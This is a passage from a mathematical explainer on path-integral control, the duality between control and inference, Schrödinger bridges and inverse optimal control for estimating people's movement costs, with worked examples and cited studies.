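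The matching condition also explains why this model is not optimistic, even though it takes an exponential average over real noise. In the trajectory model with random dynamics, uncertainty added a bonus of about $\mathrm{Var}[V]/(2\lambda)$, as if the person could choose how the noise turned out. Over a short interval, that bonus is $\nabla V^\top W\nabla V\,dt/(2\lambda)$. The true benefit of the best control is $\tfrac12\nabla V^\top BR^{-1}B^\top\nabla V\,dt$. The matching condition makes the two equal, so the exponential average gives the right answer for a risk-neutral person.

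### Averaging over uncontrolled paths

As in the discrete model, the desirability is an average over passive paths:

$$\psi(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_0\left[\exp\left(-\frac1\lambda\left[\phi(x(t_f)) + \int_t^{t_f} q(x(s),s)\,ds\right]\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over random paths that start at $x$ and have no control. This is the Feynman–Kac formula. Kappen describes it as a simulation of drifting particles. If $q$ is not negative, each particle disappears with probability $q\,dt/\lambda$ in each short interval, and the survivors count with weight $e^{-\phi/\lambda}$.

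The same simulation gives the control. When $B$ is the identity matrix, $u^*dt$ is the average of the particles' first random kicks, each weighted by how well that particle did afterward.

The name "path integral" comes from writing out the probability density of an uncontrolled path. Up to a constant, the density multiplied by the weight is $\exp(-S/\lambda)$, with

$$S = \phi(x(t_f)) + \int_t^{t_f}\left[q + \tfrac12(\dot x - b)^\top R(\dot x - b)\right]ds$$

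when $B$ is the identity. Since $\dot x - b$ is the control that would produce the path without noise, $S$ is the cost of following the path deliberately. So this is again a Boltzmann trajectory model, with $\psi$ as its normalizer. (Random paths are too jagged to have a derivative, so $\dot x$ is shorthand for the difference over a small time step.)

### Why simple sampling fails

An easy way to evaluate the formula is to simulate many uncontrolled paths and average their weights. This works badly when good outcomes require effort, because few uncontrolled paths achieve them by chance.

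Kappen tested it on a task that lasts two time units. An object drifts with $\nu = 1$ and $R = 0.1$, so $\lambda = 0.1$, and the final cost is $\tfrac12x^2$. Halfway through the task, the object must pass a wall with two openings, from $-6$ to $-4$ and from 6 to 8. If it starts at zero, it has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of drifting through an opening. About three of 100,000 simulated paths get through, and most of those end far from zero, where their weight is negligible.

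The number of samples needed grows exponentially in the KL divergence between controlled and passive paths. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* that this divergence is a quadratic control cost, by Girsanov's theorem. Under the matching condition, it is the expected effort divided by $\lambda$. For the optimal controller starting from zero in Kappen's task, it is about 18, and $e^{18}$ is about 66 million. Less noise makes sampling harder because fewer paths reach the openings, and the lower temperature concentrates the weight on fewer of those that do.

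Kappen addressed this by computing the best noise-free path through each opening, simulating noisy paths that followed one or the other, and adjusting their weights to correct for having guided them. With 100 guided paths per starting point, his estimates were far more accurate than with 100,000 uncontrolled paths. But the method needs guiding paths that cover all the good routes, and in a harder problem finding them is itself a planning task.

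### Noise can change the best route

With nonlinear costs, noise can change what a person should do on average, which is impossible in the linear-quadratic model. In another of Kappen's simulations, a drunken spider can go home across a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is 0.2 units wide and takes four time units to cross. With low noise ($\nu = 0.001$), the spider should take the bridge because it is shorter. With high noise ($\nu = 0.1$), its random sway during the crossing has a standard deviation of 0.63, so it would almost certainly fall in. It should then walk around the lake and keep some distance from the shore.

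Noise also affects when to choose. Suppose a person must be at either $+1$ or $-1$ when the time runs out, and doesn't care which. They control their velocity, so $dx = u\,dt + d\xi$, with noise variance $\nu$ per unit time and no costs apart from effort. If $T$ is the time left, an uncontrolled path ends in a Gaussian distribution around $x$ with variance $\nu T$. The desirability is therefore proportional to the sum of its densities at the two targets:

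$$\psi \propto e^{-(x-1)^2/(2\nu T)} + e^{-(x+1)^2/(2\nu T)} \propto e^{-x^2/(2\nu T)}\cosh\frac{x}{\nu T}.$$

Since $\lambda = \nu R$, the best control is $\nu$ times the slope of $\log\psi$:

$$u^* = \frac{1}{T}\left(\tanh\frac{x}{\nu T} - x\right).$$

With a single target at $+1$, the control would be $(1-x)/T$, the constant velocity that reaches the target on time. With two targets, the person aims at $\tanh(x/\nu T)$, the average of the two targets weighted by the probability of ending at each. The probability of ending at $+1$ is $1/(1 + e^{-2x/(\nu T)})$.

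Near the middle, $\tanh(x/\nu T)$ is approximately $x/(\nu T)$, so

$$u^* \approx \frac{x}{T}\left(\frac{1}{\nu T} - 1\right).$$

When $T > 1/\nu$ the bracket is negative, and the person steers back toward the middle. When $T < 1/\nu$ it is positive, and they steer away from the middle toward the nearer target. For someone at $x = 0.2$ with $\nu = 1$, the formulas give:

| Time left $T$ | Velocity with noise | Velocity without noise | Probability of ending at $+1$ |
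|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 55% |
| 1 | −0.003 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 8 | 98% |

Early on, effort spent moving toward one target may be wasted, because noise could carry the person toward the other one anyway. Without noise, the person has no reason to wait. Kappen calls the change at $T = 1/\nu$ spontaneous symmetry breaking, the physicists' term for a symmetric system settling into one of several equivalent states. The cost-to-go has one minimum before that time and two afterward. At $T = 0.5$, the two minima are at about $\pm0.96$.

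The commitment is soft, though, because the formula changes smoothly with $T$. A person at 0.2 with half a time unit left still has a 31% chance of ending at $-1$. The critical time also depends on the distance to the targets. For targets at $\pm a$, it is $a^2/\nu$, the time remaining at which the typical drift equals the distance from the middle to a target. Kappen notes that in more complicated tasks, the best strategy could switch between waiting and committing several times.

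### One peak or several

If the person only wants to be near zero, with final cost $\tfrac12\alpha x^2$, the desirability has a single peak and the control is

$$u^* = -\frac{\alpha x}{R + \alpha T}.$$

The noise no longer appears, as happens whenever the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. With $\alpha = R = 1$, the gain is $1/(1+T)$, which is 1/3 with two time units left and 1/2 with one, the same as in the earlier two-movement example. Delaying has no benefit here because there is no decision to make.

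If the dynamics are linear and the running costs are quadratic, a mixture of such solutions still has a closed form, as in the discrete case. Each component is a linear feedback rule, but its weight depends on the state, which makes the combined rule nonlinear and produces the delayed choice.

For nonlinear problems, Kappen approximates the solution with a similar mixture. He finds the best noise-free path for each strategy and weights it by $\exp(-S_k/\lambda)$. This approximation ignores how much room each path leaves for error. It was fairly accurate for the wall with two openings, but it failed for the spider at high noise because it didn't account for the risk of falling off the bridge.

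### Two ways to shrink the time step

So far the randomness has come from the environment, but in the discrete linear-quadratic model with an entropy term, the person produces it by randomizing their controls. How that randomness behaves as the time steps get shorter depends on how the entropy weight changes with step length.

Suppose a person chooses a velocity $v$ for each step of length $\delta$, so that $x$ changes by $v\delta$ and the effort cost is $\tfrac12rv^2\delta$. By the Riccati formulas, the variance of the velocity is the entropy weight divided by $r\delta + P\delta^2$, where $P$ is the curvature of the cost-to-go. For short steps, the $P\delta^2$ term is negligible.

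If the entropy weight stays at $\lambda$ for every step as the step length $\delta$ shrinks, the variance of the velocity is about $\lambda/(r\delta)$ and grows without limit. Each displacement has variance $\lambda\delta/r$, and the random displacements in one unit of time add up to a variance of $\lambda/r$. This limit is path-integral control, in which the path is a diffusion whose noise satisfies the matching condition automatically, since $W = \lambda/r$.

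If the weight is instead $\alpha$ per unit of time, each step gets a weight of $\alpha\delta$. The velocity then has a variance of $\alpha/r$ at any step length, but the random displacements in one unit of time add up to a variance of only $\alpha\delta/r$, which goes to zero as $\delta$ shrinks. The person's choices stay random, but they average out, so the path becomes smooth.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Maximum Entropy Optimal Control*, Kim and Yang (2020) study this second kind of model directly in continuous time. They define the state's motion as the average over the person's random controls. When the control enters linearly and its cost is quadratic, they show that the optimal policy is a Gaussian whose mean is the ordinary optimal control. Its covariance is $\alpha R^{-1}$, the matrix version of $\alpha/r$. Their planning equation is still nonlinear in general, but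 it doesn't need a matching condition.

Whether the weight is fixed per step or per second matters when fitting data. Suppose $r = 1$ and the weight is 0.04. With a fixed weight per step, the random part of the path has a standard deviation of about 0.2 after one second, whether the steps last 0.1 or 0.01 seconds. With a fixed weight per second, it is 0.063 for the longer steps and 0.02 for the shorter ones. A researcher who switches to a faster motion tracker and keeps the weight per second would predict less scatter from the same person. With very short steps, a model with a fixed weight per second needs another source of noise to explain visible scatter in the path.

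### Schrödinger bridges

In all these problems the modeler specifies a final cost. Sometimes it's more natural to specify the distribution of final states, such as when an experimenter has measured where people's hands end up. A Schrödinger bridge is the random process closest in KL divergence to a given reference process, among those with the specified distributions of starting and final states. If the reference is passive movement and the matching condition holds, the bridge is also the way to get from one distribution to the other that takes the least effort.

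*Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (Tang, 2026) presents these bridges as a common framework for methods that generate images and other data by gradually transforming noise. Most bridges require an iterative method, such as Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately adjusts two functions, but the Gaussian case does not.

Ito and Kashima's 2022 paper on density control solved that case in discrete time. A person's state follows linear, deterministic dynamics and must go from one Gaussian distribution to another, while the person minimizes effort minus entropy. The optimal policy is the same linear-Gaussian rule as before, with a final-state weight that produces the required spread. The resulting path distribution is the Schrödinger bridge for the same system driven by pure noise, because effort minus entropy equals the divergence from random controls up to a constant,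 as shown earlier.

For example, a person makes two movements with $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, an effort cost of $\tfrac12u_t^2$ and $\lambda = 1$. The starting positions have a variance of 4 around the target. Random movements would raise this to 6, but the final variance must be 2. A final cost of $\tfrac14x_2^2$ achieves this. The Riccati recursion gives gains of 1/4 and then 1/3, with policy variances of 3/4 and 2/3. The variance of the position falls from 4 to $\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot4 + \tfrac34 = 3$ and then to $\tfrac49\cdot3 + \tfrac23 = 2$.

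Ito and Kashima also consider exact endpoints. If both ends are fixed, the person follows the passive process conditioned on arriving, a discrete version of a Brownian bridge. In the two-movement example, the last movement must cancel the remaining distance, so it has no randomness and its entropy is minus infinity. This makes the objective infinite, so we can't call the policy optimal, even though it uses finite effort. Every Schrödinger bridge is a mixture of these conditioned processes, one for each pair of endpoints.

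*Analytic Bridge Diffusions for Controlled Path Generation* (Chertkov, 2026) extends the closed form to final distributions with several peaks. It assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic running cost around a moving guide point, a known starting state and a final distribution that can be any mixture of Gaussians. The optimal control is again a weighted combination of linear rules. The state distribution at every intermediate time is also an explicit mixture of Gaussians, so one can calculate how likely the person is to be anywhere at any moment without simulating paths.

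Here the modeler sets the probability of ending at $+1$, which depended on the starting position in the two-target problem, and the formula gives the control that produces it. In a simple check, the passive process starts at zero and ends with variance 1, and the required final distribution has the same variance but mean $m$. The optimal control is then a constant push of $m$.

The final distribution is exact by construction, so adjusting the running cost changes only the paths. In one test, Chertkov tuned 20 parameters to keep paths inside a curved corridor. This reduced his measure of deviation from the corridor by 35% and left the final distribution unchanged. He also computed examples with up to 32 dimensions and, separately, up to 16 peaks.

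The exact formula requires a single known starting state. For a distribution of starting states, Chertkov draws 60 of them, solves a separate problem for each and averages the results. He notes that this is not the exact bridge between the two distributions, which would need an iterative solution. Requiring a known starting state is a fairly mild restriction when modeling people, since an observer can usually see where a movement begins. The quadratic running cost is more limiting because, as with Todorov's mixtures, it cannot represent an obstacle in the middle of a room.

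## In what sense are control and inference the same problem?

Desirability is an average of $\exp(-\text{cost}/\lambda)$ over uncontrolled paths. The probability of a later observation is an average of the same form. Researchers call such correspondences the duality of control and inference, but they use the name for several different claims. Kalman's duality matches the equations of two linear problems. Todorov's duality identifies desirability with a quantity used in estimating hidden states. The variational claim is that finding a good policy is a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

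### Kalman's duality

Suppose a navigator tracks a ship from noisy readings. The ship's state follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + w_t$, where the process noise has covariance $W$. Each reading is $y_t = Hx_t + v_t$, where the measurement noise has covariance $\Omega$. If all the noise is Gaussian, the best estimate comes from the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960. The covariance of the navigator's uncertainty just before each reading follows

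$$\Sigma_{t+1} = W + A\Sigma_tA^\top - A\Sigma_tH^\top(\Omega + H\Sigma_tH^\top)^{-1}H\Sigma_tA^\top.$$

Todorov's (2014) lecture slides show this next to the Riccati recursion for control. The two are the same if we replace $\Sigma$ with $P$, $A$ with $A^\top$, $H$ with $B^\top$, $W$ with $Q$ and $\Omega$ with $R$, and reverse time.

In the two-movement example, $P$ took the values 1, 1/2 and 1/3 going backward from the end. The same numbers arise when someone measures the length of a table twice. If their initial uncertainty and the noise in each measurement both have variance 1, the variance of their estimate falls to 1/2 after one measurement and 1/3 after two.

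Kim and Mehta (2024), in *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control*, explain where the match comes from. An estimator has to decide how much weight to give each measurement, and these weights play the part of controls. Call the weights $-u_0$ and $-u_1$, and measure length relative to the initial guess. The mean squared error is then

$$(1+u_0+u_1)^2 + u_0^2 + u_1^2,$$

which is twice the cost in the two-movement example. Both problems have the solution $u_0 = u_1 = -1/3$, so each measurement gets a weight of one third.

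The match between control and inference is exact for linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, but it pairs quantities that have little to do with each other. Effort corresponds to measurement noise, and the cost of being in a bad state corresponds to random drift. The match doesn't involve the temperature, so it implies nothing about how variable a person's behavior should be.

Whether Kalman's duality extends to nonlinear problems is disputed. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov argues that it doesn't, because a nonlinear drift has no transpose. He also objects that the duality matches $P$ to a covariance, whereas an exponential relation between costs and probabilities would match it to an inverse covariance. He concludes that the duality is an artifact of the linear case.

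Kim and Mehta instead attribute the difficulty to the reversal of time. In a nonlinear problem, the best weights may depend on the readings so far, but the matching control system runs backward from the end of the task. They resolve this with an equation that runs backward but uses only past readings, and they recover Kalman's version as a special case. Todorov's conclusion was therefore too strong, although equations of this kind are usually much harder to solve numerically.

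### Todorov's duality

Todorov's alternative, proposed in *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing*, is to treat the goal as a pretend measurement. Suppose a person wants to be holding a cup one second from now. We imagine that the second has passed and that a sensor has registered the hand around the cup, and then ask which muscle activations led there.

To make this precise, we need a smoother, which estimates a hidden state from readings taken both before and after it. The later readings enter through the backward message, $r_t(x) = p(y_t, \dots, y_T \mid x_t = x)$, the probability of all the readings from time $t$ on if the state is $x$. It satisfies

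$$r_t(x) = p(y_t \mid x)\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, r_{t+1}(x').$$

The planning equation of a linearly solvable problem is

$$z_t(x) = \exp(-q(x)/\lambda)\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z_{t+1}(x').$$

Control and inference use the same recursion. The passive dynamics are the prior, $\exp(-q/\lambda)$ is the likelihood of the pretend measurement, and desirability is proportional to the backward message. The optimal policy is the posterior distribution of the next state.

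In the chain with states A, B and a goal, each step before the goal costs 1, and $\lambda = 1$. Imaginary wanderers move through the chain at random, each with a lamp that stays lit through a step with probability $e^{-1}$, about 37%. A wanderer who starts at B reaches the goal with the lamp still lit with probability 0.192, which is the desirability of B. Of those who do, 96% went straight from B to the goal. A person acting optimally chooses to make that move with the same probability.

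The identity between control and inference is exact under the conditions that make the planning equation linear. These are a KL control cost and noise that the person can fully reshape or, in continuous time, the matching condition.

In the linear case, Todorov replaces the Kalman filter with an information filter, which tracks the inverse of the covariance. Control then corresponds to process noise and the state cost to measurement, the reverse of Kalman's pairing. Mitter and Newton had published a related duality for continuous time in 2003. According to *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering II* (2022), their duality leads to the equations of smoothing, while the newer extension of Kalman's duality leads to the equation of filtering.

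These results do not show that every control problem is an inference problem. Todorov points out that the correspondence covers the nonlinear estimation problems people usually study, but only a special family of control problems. He conjectures that control problems outside this family may have no estimation counterpart.

The identity also assumes that the person knows their current state. A single calculation can combine real readings from the past with pretend readings from the future, but Todorov notes that the result is only approximately optimal. This approach fails when the best action depends on how uncertain the person is, such as when they should explore before committing.

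### The backward message in numbers

Take one movement with $x' = x + u$, a final cost of $\tfrac12x'^2$ and a control prior of $\mathcal{N}(0, \lambda)$, which stands for an effort cost of $\tfrac12u^2$. At the end of the movement, the message is $\exp(-x'^2/2\lambda)$. This is the likelihood, up to a constant, of reading zero from a position sensor with variance $\lambda$. One step earlier, we average over the unknown control:

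$$r(x) = \int \mathcal{N}(u; 0, \lambda)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x+u)^2}{2\lambda}\right)du = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{4\lambda}\right).$$

Multiplying the logarithm by $-\lambda$ gives $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12x^2$ plus a constant, so the curvature is 1/2. The Riccati recursion gives the same value, $P = 1/(1+1)$.

Inference also gives the correct policy. The pretend reading has prior variance $2\lambda$ and covariance $\lambda$ with $u$, so the Kalman gain for estimating $u$ is $\lambda/(2\lambda) = 1/2$. A reading of zero moves the estimate of $u$ from 0 to $-x/2$ and leaves a variance of $\lambda/2$, matching the mean and variance of the Boltzmann policy.

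One more step back, the curvature is 1/3, as it was for the desirability in the two-movement example. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 also appeared in the table-measuring example, where the numbers were variances that fell as measurements accumulated. Here they are inverse variances multiplied by $\lambda$, and they fall because a single reading at the end constrains each earlier position less.

### The variational claim

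The distribution that minimizes the free energy $F(q)$ is proportional to $p_0\exp(-C/\lambda)$. If we treat $p_0$ as the prior and $\exp(-C/\lambda)$ as the likelihood, this distribution is the posterior given by Bayes' theorem. Theodorou and Todorov derive path-integral control from this relationship.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest distribution in a manageable set. If the person can change only their policy, the maximum causal entropy policy produces the closest distribution, whatever the dynamics and costs. That policy gives the exact posterior if the dynamics are deterministic or the problem is an LMDP.

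Otherwise a gap remains. For the commuter at the lift bridge, the gap is 7.6 minutes, which is how much they would gain if they could influence the bridge under the penalty the model sets for doing so. Closing the gap would make the inference more accurate but the prediction worse.

*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) notes that the variational approximation is exact in the linear-Gaussian case, which means the method finds the true posterior. But with uncontrolled noise that posterior is optimistic, so computing it exactly still doesn't give risk-neutral control.

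The table sets out what each claim matches. "Evidence" is the overall probability of the pretend measurements.

| In the control problem | Kalman's duality | Todorov's duality | Variational claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-to-go | $P$ matches the filter's covariance | $V = -\lambda\log r$ plus a constant | Upper bound on $-\lambda\log(\text{evidence})$ |
| State cost | Process noise | Likelihood | Likelihood |
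| Cost of control | Measurement noise | Prior on transitions | Prior on controls |
| Exact for | Linear dynamics, quadratic costs, Gaussian noise | KL control cost, with all noise open to control | Deterministic dynamics or an LMDP |

### Planning with estimation software

If a control problem is also an inference problem, a program that estimates hidden states can plan movements. Watson, Abdulsamad and Peters (2019), in *Stochastic Optimal Control as Approximate Input Inference*, built a planner for robots on this basis. It treats the controls as unknown inputs to the system and estimates them in a loop:

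1. Start with a Gaussian guess for the control at every step.
2. Run a filter forward, treating the target states and controls as noisy readings. A larger cost weight means a more precise reading.
3. Run a smoother backward to get the joint distribution of state and control at each step.
4. Use the new distribution of controls as the next guess, re-estimate the temperature, and repeat.

The feedback gain is the covariance of control and state divided by the variance of the state. For nonlinear systems, the planner linearizes the dynamics around the current path.

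Watson and colleagues show that the backward messages follow the Riccati recursion when the dynamics are linear and deterministic, and the prior over the controls is very broad and outweighed by the pretend readings. Their method treats effort as one of these readings, so the prior is a separate term that keeps each update small, but in the one-movement example the prior was the effort cost.

Watson and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated pendulum swing-up tasks. On the simplest, it predicted a cost of 13,500 and averaged 13,700 over 100 noisy trials. The iterative linear-quadratic regulator, the repeated linearization that Lall describes, predicted 1,660 but averaged 111,000. They attribute this to plans that ran the motor at its limits and left no room to correct disturbances. The reported gaps are even larger on the two harder tasks, but the paper lists the same average cost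 for each competing method on both, which may be a copying error.

Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, borrowed another tool from estimation. They passed a few well-chosen points through the dynamics and fitted a Gaussian to the results, instead of computing derivatives. For a double pendulum on a cart, each iteration took 3% as long as an iteration of the iterative linear-quadratic regulator. They also made a simulated humanoid stand up, with a cost of 48 using 88 points. The cross-entropy method, which samples control sequences and concentrates on the best, had costs of 60 to 63 with 100 samples and 34 to 52 with 1,000 (10th to 90th percentiles).

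The method can also do worse than ordinary planning when sensors are poor. In a simulated quadcopter flip with accurate sensors, inference gave costs of 40–41, against 49–68 for the iterative linear-quadratic regulator with feedback. With poor sensors, the costs for inference rose to 113–126, against 54–73 for the regulator. Watson and colleagues explain that the inference planner makes weaker corrections when its state estimate is uncertain, and they call control as inference inherently risk-seeking.

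Inference is also harder with pretend measurements than with real ones. A ship's sensors provide measurements throughout the voyage, while a goal may constrain only the end of a task. Watson and colleagues note that planning therefore often starts further from the solution than state estimation does, which makes convergence harder to guarantee.

### The stipulated likelihood

An obvious objection to treating this as a theory of behavior is that nobody takes the pretend measurement. The navigator can test the likelihood, which describes a real sensor, but $\exp(-C/\lambda)$ doesn't describe any real measurement. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs a "belief in optimality". They introduce an event that means "this behavior is optimal" and make its probability proportional to $\exp(-C/\lambda)$ so that the log-likelihood reproduces the cost. Another decreasing function,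 such as $1/(1+C/\lambda)$, would also define a posterior but would predict different behavior.

The exponential isn't entirely arbitrary, however. As Todorov observes, costs add while probabilities multiply, and the exponential turns sums into products. With the alternative function, two steps that each cost $\lambda$ would have a joint probability of 1/4 if we multiplied their separate probabilities, but 1/3 if we applied the function to their total cost. Among decreasing functions, only exponentials make the two calculations agree for all costs.

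A sensor's variance is a fact about the sensor, but no such fact determines the temperature $\lambda$. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on what the modeler holds fixed. In the one-movement example, the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \lambda)$ widens as $\lambda$ rises, and the gain stays at 1/2. If the prior is instead $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, perhaps because it represents the person's habits, the gain is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which falls from 0.91 at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 0.09 at $\lambda = 10$.

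Input inference for control re-estimates $\lambda$ from the expected cost of the current plan, so $\lambda$ falls as the plan improves. Here $\lambda$ is therefore a setting of the search procedure, and we shouldn't interpret it as a measure of how randomly a person behaves.

The usual reply, which is correct, is that the identity concerns computation. Given the costs, the passive dynamics and $\lambda$, the two problems have the same solution, whether or not the likelihood describes a real event and whatever happens in the brain. The identity therefore can't provide empirical support for the Boltzmann model. Todorov reviews experiments in which people combine sensory cues roughly as Bayesian inference predicts, but those results don't show that people also act according to a Boltzmann distribution. Conversely, someone could follow the optimal policy of an LMDP from a memorized table without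 inferring anything.

Todorov suggests that the brain's sensory and motor systems may share algorithms and neural representations. *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (2021) proposes how similar circuits could carry out inference in the sensory cortex and control in the motor cortex. These hypotheses need their own evidence. Todorov points out that neurons in motor areas fire well before the movements they relate to, by about 200 milliseconds for reaching, which would make sense if the brain represented several future moments at once. But any system that plans ahead could produce the same delay.

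## How are a person's costs estimated with these models?

To estimate what a person cares about, a researcher observes their movements or choices and looks for the costs that make those observations most probable. This reverses the problem of predicting behavior from known costs. Engineers call it inverse optimal control, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. It is hard because the normalizer changes with every candidate cost function. In the exact models we can calculate the normalizer, and sometimes we can avoid it altogether.

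### The exact likelihood

For a linear-quadratic problem with deterministic dynamics, we take the logarithm of the stacked Gaussian. A person who starts at $x_0$ and produces the controls $\mathbf{u}$ has log-likelihood

$$\log P(\mathbf{u} \mid x_0) = -\frac{C - C^*}{\lambda} + \tfrac12 \log\det H - \frac{mT}{2}\log(2\pi\lambda).$$

The difference $C - C^*$ is how much worse the observed trajectory is than the best one under the candidate costs. The determinant of $H$ is large when the candidate costs rise steeply around the best trajectory. Few alternatives are then nearly as good, so staying close to the best trajectory is stronger evidence for those costs. The last term depends on the number of control values, $mT$, and lowers the likelihood of high temperatures because they spread probability over a wider range of trajectories.

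With the cost weights held fixed, the best-fitting $\lambda$ is the average excess cost multiplied by $2/(mT)$. If someone's trajectories in the two-movement example cost 0.09 more than the minimum on average, the estimate is $\lambda = 0.09$.

We can also add up the likelihood one movement at a time, using the gains and curvatures from the Riccati recursion:

$$\log \pi_t(u_t \mid x_t) = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}(u_t + K_t x_t)^\top M_t (u_t + K_t x_t) + \tfrac12\log\det M_t - \frac{m}{2}\log(2\pi\lambda).$$

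With deterministic dynamics, the two versions give the same total. With random dynamics and a risk-neutral person, only the stepwise version is correct. For example, if a gust pushes a cyclist toward the ditch, the total cost rises even though the cyclist did not cause it, while the stepwise likelihood depends only on how the cyclist responds.

### Matching second moments

To find the best weights, we need the slope of the log-likelihood. Write the cost as a weighted sum $C = \sum_k \theta_k f_k(\tau)$, where each feature $f_k$ is a sum of squares or products, such as $\tfrac12\sum_t u_t^2$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f_k]/\lambda$, so

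$$\frac{\partial \log P(\tau)}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[f_k] - f_k(\tau)\Big).$$

The slope is the feature's predicted average minus its observed value. At the best fit, the model reproduces the observed averages of all the squares and products in the cost.

In the two-movement example with all weights equal to 1, a start one unit from the target and $\lambda = 0.09$, the final position has mean $1/3$ and variance 0.06. The predicted average of its square is therefore $1/9 + 0.06 \approx 0.171$. If the observed average is 0.10, the slope for the final (accuracy) weight is $(0.171 - 0.10)/(2 \times 0.09) \approx 0.4$. The slope is positive, so a larger weight would fit better.

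Monfort and colleagues compute the predicted averages by carrying the state's mean and covariance forward through the task. At a fixed temperature, the negative log-likelihood is a convex function of the weights, because $\log Z$ is the logarithm of an integral of exponentials of linear functions of the weights. A descent search therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, provided $H$ stays positive definite.

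However, second moments combine bias and scatter, so an average squared miss of 0.171 could come from someone who stops a third of a unit short with modest scatter, or from someone who is right on average but scatters more. For a given starting position, the likelihood depends on the data only through the features in the cost. Two people with quite different movements can therefore get the same estimates, and a good match on those features doesn't show that the rest of the Gaussian fits the data.

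### Early applications to people

Monfort and colleagues applied this method to hand movements in 2015. They used 120 depth-camera videos of people doing everyday things such as making cereal and taking medicine, which they divided into nine types of movement, including reaching, eating and placing. For each type, they estimated a running cost on velocity and acceleration and a final cost on the hand's distance from its target. They kept about a tenth of the sequences, 63 trajectories, for testing. The model then had to identify the type of movement after seeing only part of it:

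| Share of the movement observed | Accuracy, boundaries between movements given | Accuracy, boundaries inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 82.5% | 69.8% |
| 60% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 77.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier method, which modeled activities and objects without estimating costs, had reached 86.0% and 68.2% when given whole movements. These results are not directly comparable, because Monfort and colleagues had merged some of the original categories and split another, and they used the hand's final position as the target of a placing movement. The perfect scores in the last row are also less impressive than they look, because the hand has already reached its target by then.

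Log loss, the paper's preferred measure, gives a cleaner comparison. By that measure, the linear-quadratic model combined with prior information about distances and typical sequences of activities predicted targets better than the prior information alone. The model was also fast, processing all 63 test trajectories in about a second on a laptop-class processor of the time. The improvement in prediction is decent evidence that quadratic costs help predict where a hand is going, but much weaker evidence that the estimated weights describe what people care about, since the study had no independent measure of that.

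The method assumes that people know the state they are in. Suppose someone makes one movement toward a target, with effort and accuracy weights of 1, so their gain is 1/2 and they correct half the distance they perceive. If their view is poor and their best estimate is on average half the true distance, they will correct a quarter of the true distance on average. A modeler who assumed perfect vision would infer an accuracy weight of 1/3 instead of 1.

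Chen and Ziebart (2015), in *Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems*, extended the approach to people who only partially observe the state. They related its predictions closely to the optimal control laws for that setting and reported benefits on synthetic and real data. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control* (2023) points out that matching feature averages estimates the cost function but does not easily extend to other quantities an experimenter may want, such as a person's motor noise or beliefs about how the task works.

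### Reading costs from transitions

In a linearly solvable problem, a researcher can estimate costs without solving the planning problem. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) does this by estimating the cost-to-go and then the state costs.

The data are observed moves from one state to the next. Let $b(x)$ be the number of moves that start in state $x$ and $a(x')$ the number that end in $x'$. The optimal policy is proportional to $p(x' \mid x)\exp(-V(x'))$, with $\lambda = 1$. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood is therefore

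$$L(V) = \sum_{x'} a(x')\,V(x') + \sum_x b(x)\,\log\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\exp(-V(x')).$$

This function is convex in $V$, since the first sum is linear and each logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. (It isn't convex in the desirability $z$, and Dvijotham and Todorov found that minimizing over $z$ was slower and sometimes stopped at local minima.) Once we have $V$, the linear equation gives the cost of each state before the goal:

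$$q(x) = V(x) + \log\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\exp(-V(x')).$$

Adding a constant to every $V$ changes neither the likelihood nor these state costs.

In the chain with states A, B and a goal, the person moves from A to B 82% of the time and from B to the goal 96% of the time. If the passive dynamics give each move a probability of one half, the method recovers the true cost of 1 in both states. But the modeler has to know the passive dynamics. Suppose the modeler wrongly believes that someone at A would drift to B 80% of the time without trying. The same observations then imply a cost of 0.08 at A and 2.39 at B, and the modeler would wrongly conclude that the person hardly minds waiting at A.

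One can also estimate the state costs directly. That problem is convex too, but every step of the search requires solving the planning problem again. Dvijotham and Todorov show that the 2008 maximum entropy method estimates state costs this way when the passive dynamics are uniform. If the number of available moves varies between states, the state costs also need an adjustment equal to the logarithm of that number. On a simulated grid with obstacles, Dvijotham and Todorov's own method gave the same result as the maximum entropy method about 20 times faster.

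In that test, the behavior came from an ordinary decision problem with a list of actions, so the linearly solvable model was only an approximation. The policy it recovered cost 6% more than the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% more on a grid of size 40. These figures are favorable partly because every method was given the exact visit frequencies, which is equivalent to unlimited data. With 12,000 observed moves of a simulated pendulum, estimating a separate value for every state worked poorly, but using ten smooth, adjustable functions recovered the cost-to-go quite accurately.

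Sparse data are a particular problem for states that nobody enters. If a person could have moved to a state but never did, the likelihood keeps increasing with the state's estimated cost-to-go, so the estimate goes to infinity. Todorov left such states blank when he tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill. These tests all used simulated controllers, so they show that the calculation works but not that it recovers human costs.

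### Treating any smooth cost as locally quadratic

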